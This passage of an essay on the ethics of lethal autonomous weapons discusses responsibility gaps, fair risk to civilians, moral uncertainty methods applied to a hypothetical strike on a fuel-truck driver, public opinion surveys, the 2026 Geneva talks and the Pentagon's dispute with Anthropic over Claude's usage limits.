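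Skerker and colleagues accept, however, that using an unsophisticated autonomous weapon doesn't hand the killing over to anyone, because such a weapon isn't an agent. The distinction therefore implies, oddly, that the officer could send a crude device that attacks anything shaped like a truck, but would wrong the driver by sending a better one that also recognises surrender. The better weapon would supposedly be enough of an agent for her to hand the killing over to it, yet not enough of one to have duties. Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this kind of objection to autonomous weapons. As Skerker and colleagues report his view, the machine makes no decisions of its own and only carries out conditional orders that people programmed earlier.

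They reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise an enemy could justifiably attack a retired engineer for an aircraft he worked on thirty years ago. This is a good reason not to treat the programmer as the killer, but it doesn't rule out the officer, who does use the weapon.

It is also unclear why soldiers couldn't agree to let an enemy use an autonomous weapon against them. A client can allow her accountant to consult another firm, and a patient can allow a surgeon to use a robot that selects where to cut. The patient gives her permission to the surgeon, so she cedes nothing to the robot. Soldiers may not have agreed to anything like this yet, but armies could change the current terms.

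Skerker and colleagues claim less than their conclusion might suggest. They leave conscripts for another argument, and say their account could explain people's aversion to killing by machines even if soldiers are not really moral equals. Perhaps it does, but explaining why people feel wronged doesn't establish that they are. One of the three authors doesn't feel that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

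### Killing for no reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also have an argument that would apply even to a machine with perfect judgement. They hold that anyone who decides a matter of life and death must act for the right reasons. They think a machine can't do this because it lacks the mental states needed to act for any reason at all.

*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes the main example from an argument against using these weapons. A sociopath enlists in a just war because he likes following orders. He doesn't enjoy anyone's pain and he obeys every rule, but he never sees the fact that an act will hurt someone as a reason not to do it. According to the argument, if we would be uneasy about sending him, we should be uneasy about sending a machine.

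Dombrovszki objects that driverless cars may also have to make life-and-death decisions, for example when a crash is unavoidable, yet few people want to ban them for lacking moral motives. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody sends a car out to kill. A stronger objection is that human soldiers often have bad motives. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Only an army whose soldiers were certain to act for the right reasons would be better in this respect.

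Like an autonomous weapon, an artillery shell has no reasons for killing, and we judge the reasons of the gunner who fires it. Suppose a gunner hates an enemy driver's ethnic group and is delighted to kill him, but fires only because of a lawful order that would have been justified whoever was driving. The gunner is a worse person than a colleague who fires with regret, but it is hard to believe that the driver was entitled to be killed by the colleague instead. The gunner's motives matter more to our opinion of him than to what he owed the driver. If that's right, a machine doesn't wrong the driver by lacking motives, and the officer who sends it may have good reasons for doing so.

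### Who answers for the death?

Sparrow (2007) had earlier raised a different objection in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. Its sensors and orders are not faulty. A human pilot would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft makes the decision.

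It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they weren't negligent, because they built a system that learns from experience and told the army that it might attack the wrong targets. The commander accepted a risk, as she would with artillery that might miss. But Sparrow thinks that the more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to punish her for its choices. He also rejects punishing the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. If we built machines whose suffering mattered like ours, we would have as much reason to keep them out of danger as we do human soldiers, so there would be little point in sending them instead.

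Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible when a machine decides to kill. He thinks a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death, because we owe our enemies at least that much respect and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be fully responsible themselves.

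The comparison with existing weapons gives mixed results. Sparrow exempts long-range artillery because the commander is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. But he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong, partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. These positions are consistent, but it is surprising that a mine fails the test, since we can usually say that whoever laid it is responsible for what it does.

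Simpson and Müller argue that his example of child soldiers counts against his view. They accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for what a child does, as when two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993 and their parents could not have foreseen it. But when children abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army killed people in Uganda, its leader Joseph Kony was responsible, along with the adults who helped him. Someone who gives a dangerous task to an agent that isn't competent to do it is responsible for the result, just as someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes.

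This deals with reckless commanders, but perhaps not with a careful one whose well-tested machine does something nobody could have expected. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. The victims' relatives would then have someone to complain to, and punishing her would be less unfair because she volunteered for it, but she wouldn't be guilty. If a minister signs such a promise and the machine then bombs prisoners for reasons she couldn't have foreseen, we can demand that she resign and that her government pay compensation, but it would be strange to call her a murderer.

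The gap matters less in the driver's case, because his killing was justified and nobody deserves blame for it. If his relatives still want an explanation, the officer can tell them that she sent the weapon to destroy fuel trucks and he was driving one.

### Simpson and Müller on fair risks

Real machines will sometimes kill the wrong people. Arkin and others defend the machines by arguing that they could cause fewer deaths overall. Simpson and Müller want to defend them without comparing total deaths, because in the just war tradition, a large benefit to some people doesn't justify violating the rights of others.

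They start from ordinary engineering. Every bridge has a required level of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If a properly built bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, its failure may be nobody's fault, because making it stronger would have taken resources from better uses. Similarly, if a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, the company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates without having been wrong to sell the drug.

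An autonomous weapon's tolerance level would limit how often it attacks people who aren't liable. Public authorities would have to set and enforce the limit, engineers would have to build the weapon to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in approved conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But even if they all did their jobs, the weapon could still wrongly kill some people without anyone being to blame. So Simpson and Müller accept a narrower gap than Sparrow's and ask whether creating it is ever permissible.

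The obvious objection is that an army using robots protects its own soldiers by shifting risk onto foreign civilians, who never agreed to it. To explain when this would be unfair, Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and the government can choose a policy to reduce the danger. They add two policies, G and H, to the example.

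| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than they were so that the rest can be safer. Lenman thinks we must aim our precautions at the safety of each person affected and be able to justify the risk to each of them. F fails this test. Under G, the benefits are unequal but everyone is safer than before. H would be fairer than G, but if H isn't available, nobody has good reason to prefer doing nothing.

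Simpson and Müller think robots can be like policy G. Let r₁ be a civilian's risk of being wrongly killed by an army of human soldiers, and r₂ her risk from an army that includes robots. They set two conditions:

1. r₂ must be lower than r₁.
2. r₂ must be as low as is technologically feasible.

If both conditions hold, civilians gain even though the other side's soldiers gain more. Simpson and Müller compare the robots to a dam that might burst but leaves a valley safer than natural flooding did. They expect some robots to meet both conditions, especially in the air, under water and against armoured vehicles, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

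The argument depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A river floods whether or not anyone builds a dam, but an army decides to invade. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow considers the related claim that civilians would consent to robots because poorly trained or racist young soldiers would be worse. He answers that this consent is coerced, since the army threatens civilians with something worse if they refuse. Simpson and Müller rely on what civilians have reason to accept, not on actual consent, but the same doubt applies. If the war is unjust, civilians can reasonably compare the robots with no invasion at all. If a country has a just cause and would otherwise have to send soldiers, r₁ seems a fair baseline.

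The conditions also compare risks within one war. Suppose a villager has a 1% chance of being wrongly killed in a war fought by soldiers and a 0.6% chance in one fought partly by robots. If robots raise the probability of war from 10% to 20%, because fewer of a state's own soldiers die, her overall risk rises from 0.1% to 0.12%. Simpson and Müller take seriously the worry that robots make war more likely, and describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for using robots justly.

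They argue for protecting people who aren't liable to be killed, but leave open who those people are. On the responsibility account, these people include soldiers defending their country, and perhaps many conscripts on the other side. A weapon that spared every civilian but attacked everyone in uniform could then have a very high error rate.

### Can a liable person be wronged by how he dies?

For a consequentialist, the driver's complaint matters only through its effects. Simpson and Müller suggest that people might dread death by robot so much that they would prefer a higher risk of death from human soldiers. Suppose robots would reduce the deaths in a battle from 100 to 90. A consequentialist would object to them only if the dread and other bad effects were worse than ten deaths, and she would drop the objection if people stopped being afraid.

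On Benbaji and Statman's view, whether killing by machine wrongs combatants depends on the rules armies follow. If states adopted and obeyed a fair rule that only people may select human targets, soldiers would keep a right not to be killed by a machine's decision. They would probably lose that right if armies openly used autonomous weapons for decades and recruits kept joining. On Scanlon's theory, the driver could object only by pointing to a burden that the machine adds. The most plausible burden is losing the chance that a person watching him would take pity, but he also escapes the risk that a person would kill him out of spite after he surrendered.

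If killing the driver is justified because he has lost his right not to be killed, it is harder to explain how a machine's decision could wrong him. He can still object to some ways of being killed, since someone who is liable to be shot isn't liable to be tortured to death when a bullet would stop him just as well. But torture adds suffering, whereas the driver dies from the same missile in the same way whether a person or a machine decides. Anyone who claims that he is wronged therefore has to say that people keep a right against being treated with contempt even when it does them no further harm, as the example of mutilated corpses suggests.

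Combatants may have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision, but it can't be very strong. If an autonomous weapon had been the only thing that could stop the men who were murdering the Yazidis, it would have been absurd to let the murders continue because the murderers had a right to be killed by a human. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly argues that any objection must outweigh strong moral reasons for developing these weapons. If a human soldier could do the job equally well and at no greater risk to anyone, even a weak right might be enough to require sending him.

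The complaint is more serious if the driver isn't liable and the officer kills him as a lesser evil. He still has his right to life, and somebody owes his family a justification and probably compensation. A machine can't owe them anything, and the officer can only if she knew enough about what the weapon would do to judge that deaths like his were worth causing.

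## How should a framework be chosen when people disagree about which is right?

Philosophers disagree about what could make it permissible to kill the truck driver, and the artillery officer can't wait for them to agree. If she had read Benbaji and Statman, McMahan and Brandt, she might reasonably think any of them could be right. She would then be morally uncertain, meaning unsure which moral theory is true, even if she knew every fact about the driver. Her army also has to follow some rule while its soldiers, its enemies and the public disagree with one another.

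### One strike and three theories

Suppose the driver is a conscript in an invading army and the officer is defending her country. Her credence in a theory is how likely she thinks it is to be true. She has some credence in the agreement theory, some in act consequentialism, and some in a strict version of the responsibility account, on which the driver has done too little to be liable. The values below are invented, and leaving the driver alone has a value of zero on every theory.

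| Theory | Credence | Value of the strike | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.5 | +10 | +5 |
| Strict responsibility | 0.3 | −100 | −30 |
| Act consequentialism | 0.2 | +5 | +1 |

She could act on the theory she finds most probable, the agreement theory, and order the strike. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, call this approach "My Favorite Theory" and argue against it. One difficulty is that the answer depends on how she counts theories. The agreement theory might come in two versions, one in which conscripts are bound by their own tacit consent and one in which they are bound by their state's authority to agree for them. If she finds these equally likely, she gives each a credence of 0.25. The responsibility account, which forbids the strike, is then the most probable theory, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

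MacAskill and Ord also reject "My Favorite Option", under which she would do whatever is most likely to be right. Splitting a theory doesn't affect this method, since she is still 70% confident that the strike is right. But the method doesn't account for how bad the strike would be if it were wrong, so she could kill someone for a minor advantage while thinking it 30% likely that she was doing something close to murder.

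MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose in *Moral Uncertainty* that we add up the last column of the table, much as we would if we were unsure about the facts. They call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports it. The total is −24, so by this method the officer should not fire.

If the strike's value under the strict responsibility account were −10 instead of −100, the total would be +3 and she should fire. The total is zero at −20, so she has to know whether that theory's objection to the strike is more than twice as strong as the agreement theory's support for it, and neither theory provides a unit for comparing the two.

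She can make some progress here because Benbaji and Statman largely accept McMahan's view of what people owe each other outside the agreement between states. Both theories could therefore give the same value to murdering a civilian in peacetime, say −200. If killing the driver is a quarter as bad on the responsibility account, its value is −50, and the total is −9. Its value would be −10 only if she thought it a twentieth as bad as the murder. The consequentialist is harder to fit onto this scale because he counts the murder as one death among others and recognises no further wrong.

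Extreme theories cause a different problem, which MacAskill and colleagues call fanaticism. Suppose the officer has a credence of 0.01 in a form of pacifism that gives any killing a value of −10,000. That contributes −100 to the total, which is enough to rule out most ordinary strikes. If the pacifist's value is minus infinity, any credence above zero makes the total minus infinity too. If another theory also put an infinite positive value on resisting tyranny, the total would be undefined.

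### Votes and bargains

Voting avoids the need for a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues treat theories that only rank options like voters in an election. Under the Borda rule, which they favour for such theories, a theory gives an option one point for each option it ranks lower, and we multiply those points by our credence in the theory. Suppose the officer could also crater the road, which is less certain to stop the fuel but kills nobody.

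| Option | Agreement (0.5) | Strict responsibility (0.3) | Act consequentialism (0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Crater the road | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Cratering the road wins, which seems a sensible compromise, but adding an option that there is never a reason to choose can change the result. Suppose there is a second type of missile that does exactly the same as the first but costs more. Every theory ranks it just below the ordinary strike. With it on the list, the strike scores 2.2 and cratering the road 2.0, so the strike wins. It is hard to believe that the driver's life should depend on whether the army owns a more expensive version of the same missile.

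Some theories also measure how much better one option is than another, but not on a scale they share with other theories. For these, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting, which adjusts each theory's values so that they all have the same spread. If the only options are to strike or not, the difference between them is then the same size in every theory, and the strike wins by 0.7 to 0.3. In the original example, treating the theories equally therefore has the same effect as deciding that the responsibility account's objection is no stronger than any other theory's judgment.

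Nick Bostrom has suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is to be right. The delegates can bargain, giving way on issues that matter less to them. Suppose there are only two theories, which we consider equally likely, and the delegates have to set a policy on two kinds of strike.

| Theory | Strikes at the front | Strikes far behind the front |
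|---|---|---|
| Agreement | +10 | +2 |
| Strict responsibility | −3 | −8 |

The delegates might agree to allow strikes at the front and ban those behind it. If a coin toss would otherwise decide which side gets its way on everything, the agreement delegates can expect 6 and the responsibility delegates −5.5. The deal gives them 10 and −3, so both sides should take it. But the responsibility delegates do better by refusing if there will be no strikes without an agreement, and the agreement delegates do better by refusing if the army will otherwise carry out every lawful strike. Whether both sides should accept the deal therefore depends on what happens if the talks fail, and somebody has to decide that before the bargaining starts.

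### Requiring every theory to agree

The officer could be more cautious and kill only when every theory she takes seriously permits it. This would protect the driver whether the strike's value is −100 or −10 under the responsibility account.

However, if she takes pacifism seriously, this rule would forbid her to kill anyone. She could ignore theories with a credence below 0.1, but that brings back the problem of counting. If she divided the responsibility account into four equally likely versions, each would have a credence of 0.075, too low to block the strike. The rule also assumes that holding fire is the safe choice. If the fuel is for tanks about to attack a town, then according to some theories she wrongs the people in the town by sparing the driver.

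Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, deny that a person's moral credences affect what she ought to do. Suppose a soldier is 95% sure that his leader has the right to exterminate a people. By his own calculation, taking part maximises expected moral value, but his confidence doesn't make the killing any more permissible. One could reply that his credences are unreasonable. This seems right, but the calculation takes his moral judgement as its input, so it can't correct that judgement when it is bad.

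### Rules that people can accept for different reasons

An army could look for rules that people with different moral views can all accept, since it can't base its policy on one officer's confidence in each view. John Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus, and justifying rules this way is often called public justification.

People can support the ban on shooting prisoners, for example, without agreeing on why it is right. Someone who accepts the agreement theory supports it because states have agreed to it. A defender of the responsibility account supports it because killing a prisoner is hardly ever needed to stop a threat, and a consequentialist supports it because enemies surrender more readily if they expect to live.

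The permission to kill the driver is more controversial, but people may accept a rule without believing that every act it permits is right. McMahan takes this view of unjust combatants' immunity from prosecution.

It is also unclear whose acceptance matters. If only governments have to accept a rule, the conscript and the farmer have no say. If everybody has to accept it, a single pacifist can block any rule that permits killing. Defenders of public justification usually count only reasonable people's objections, so to exclude the pacifist's objection they have to explain why the pacifist is unreasonable.

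### What people believe about soldiers

In *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans accept the moral equality of combatants. They had 750 adults each read one of five invented news stories about a war between two countries, Eastland and Westria. In some stories Eastland invaded without provocation, and in others it counterattacked after being invaded. In every story, Eastland's soldiers killed 500 Westrian troops at a military base.

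According to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers*, 62.8% of respondents said that the soldiers in a story acted ethically when their country's war was defensive, but only 22% said so when it was aggressive. Many also wanted to punish soldiers merely for fighting in the war of aggression; 56.9% favoured prison and 40.6% favoured execution. When the story described the soldiers as unwilling conscripts, support for execution was 21.8%.

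Two of the stories added that Eastland's soldiers had executed unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers. About half the respondents were willing to let the executions go unpunished if Eastland was defending itself. McMahan's theory does not support this leniency, because the victims had done nothing to become liable.

Only about 150 people read each story, so each figure could be off by around eight percentage points. This is far too little to explain the gap between 62.8% and 22%, but there are other reasons for caution. In *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* (2019), McMahan points out that someone can think a conscript acts wrongly and still excuse him. The lower support for executing conscripts suggests that many respondents did. He also finds many of the answers confused. About one in eight respondents thought that a state was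 justified in fighting a war of unprovoked aggression. In a later survey, nearly three quarters agreed that ethics doesn't apply in war, which is hard to reconcile with how much the first group cared about who had started the war.

Walzer doubts that the survey shows everything we need to know about public attitudes. He suggests in *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019) that questions inviting people to think about the golden rule might produce different answers. *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019) likewise warns against leaping to broad conclusions from the survey.

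*A fundamental asymmetry in judgments of soldiers at war* (Watkins and Goodwin, 2019) reports similar results from nine studies, in which people judged soldiers' actions partly by the justice of their cause. The two psychologists describe the work in Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality?*. When they explained the principle of equality to Americans recruited online, more than half endorsed it. But when the participants considered particular cases, such as a soldier shooting a fleeing enemy, they found the same act much easier to defend if the soldier's side was in the right. The justice of the cause made no such difference for some extreme acts, such as defiling corpses or protecting enemy civilians.

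Telling participants that a soldier was following an order made no difference to their judgements, so Walzer's point that soldiers have to obey orders did not explain the pattern. Whether the soldier believed in the war mattered more. When Watkins and Goodwin described conscripts on both sides who opposed their own country's decision to fight, the gap shrank but did not disappear. They also found that people tend to identify with the just side and therefore judge its soldiers more favourably.

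*The principle of discrimination* reports two online studies, of 300 and 229 people, in which participants thought it more permissible to kill soldiers than to kill civilians.

More recent surveys have covered military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last had the least support in every country. People's views on it were related to whether they objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions, but their views on military AI in general were much less closely related to that objection. The sample did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people may have more direct experience of these weapons.

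*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. At least part of the public's opposition therefore seems to come from concern about mistakes rather than about disrespect for the people killed.

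### Does it matter what most people think?

These surveys can't show which theory is true. Nobody would conclude from Sagan and Valentino's results that the just side may massacre children. Similarly, McMahan's theory doesn't become more probable merely because most Americans judge unjust combatants harshly, especially if they do so because they identify with those combatants' opponents.

However, philosophers rely on claims about what most people think of particular cases, and surveys can show that such claims are wrong. Watkins and Goodwin's results weaken any argument for the moral equality of combatants that assumes ordinary people already believe combatants are morally equal.

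Benbaji and Statman argue that acceptance also affects what is right, because a rule must be widely followed before it can change people's rights. But they would need evidence about how soldiers and states behave, and surveys of American civilians provide little of it.

The findings are more useful for judging whether a rule will last. Watkins and Goodwin suggest that a gap between legal principles and public opinion could weaken the legitimacy of institutions such as the International Criminal Court. If the public is unwilling to punish its own soldiers for war crimes in a popular war, its government may be unwilling too.

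### The talks in Geneva

Governments, armies and companies are already making these choices. The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the members agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

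This was less than many of them wanted. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters reporting, says that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. As CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains, the members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

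The officer's cautious rule protects the driver when moral theories disagree, because she kills only if they all permit it. In Geneva, requiring consensus has the opposite effect, because every state must agree to a new restriction. When states disagree, armies remain free to use the weapons within existing law, so states that want to develop these weapons have little reason to compromise.

The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It also pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

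A ban on unpredictable weapons should appeal to people with very different moral views, because under any of them an attacker needs some idea of whom she will kill. A ban on letting machines target people is harder to justify to everyone. One could support it because a machine's decision wrongs the person it kills, or because machines will make too many mistakes. If the worry is mistakes, the ban should end once machines are accurate enough. The ban would also rule out a weapon that searched for men in a military truck driver's uniform, but perhaps not one that searched for his truck, even though either weapon would kill him.

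### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the references in *Warfare*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. It therefore rests on the assumptions that human judgement can be adequate even if it comes well before the attack, and that a soldier may be killed because of his legal status, and it doesn't address whether the war is just.

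AI developers set their own rules and can change them. In 2025, for example, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic kept some limits and came into conflict with the US government over them. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the company let the military use its model, Claude, for weapons development, intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but refused to allow lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

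Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes the dispute, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept these terms, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March, he formally found that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

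On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In August, a federal judge in California had struck down a similar designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

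The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports Anthropic's argument that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Because this argument is about mistakes, it would apply under any theory that objects to killing the wrong people, whether or not enemy soldiers are liable to be killed. It gives no reason to refuse this use once the technology is reliable.

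The department's demand for "any lawful use" treats the law as the only limit a supplier may insist on. Its best defence is probably that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. The court also took seriously the danger that a restricted model might shut down during an operation. But even if a government has the authority to decide, it can do so wrongly, and a company that refuses to take part doesn't stop the government from using another supplier.

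The court ruled on how to interpret a procurement law. It did not decide whether autonomous weapons are morally acceptable.

### Existing law as the default

If we can't agree on a moral theory, perhaps we should follow the existing laws of war until we do. Armies already train their soldiers in these laws. States with very different moral and religious traditions have accepted most of them, and no philosophical theory is as widely accepted. Both sides can also apply them without agreeing on who started the war.

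Sagan and Valentino conclude from their survey that putting revisionist principles into the law would encourage dangerous intuitions about killing civilians. If people readily excuse massacres by the side they think is right, a law that gave the just side more rights would be risky, because each side would believe it had the extra rights.

McMahan denies that their findings support this fear. Part of his disagreement with them may depend on what the new law would say. A law could take away the unjust side's permission to kill enemy soldiers without giving the just side any new permission, and it could keep the ban on attacking civilians. That would avoid the danger of extra rights, but soldiers might be afraid to surrender if losing the war could mean facing trial, since so many respondents favour executing soldiers for fighting in an unjust war.

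The revisionists' more basic objection is that the law isn't neutral between the moral theories. It permits an invader to kill a soldier defending his country, which the responsibility account condemns. Treating the law as the default puts the burden of proof on the defender, although he is the one who will die if the default is wrong. Acceptance by 128 or 163 states doesn't justify the default to him either, since the invading state may be one of them.

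The laws of war can still be a sensible default for deciding whom to punish and what no soldier may do. They are much less persuasive as a default for deciding whom to kill, because they rarely require anyone to carry out a particular attack. If the officer thinks it 30% likely that killing the driver would be a grave wrong, she can crater the road instead without breaking the laws of war. Her own army might punish her for disobeying an order, but her government could change that rule without changing international law.
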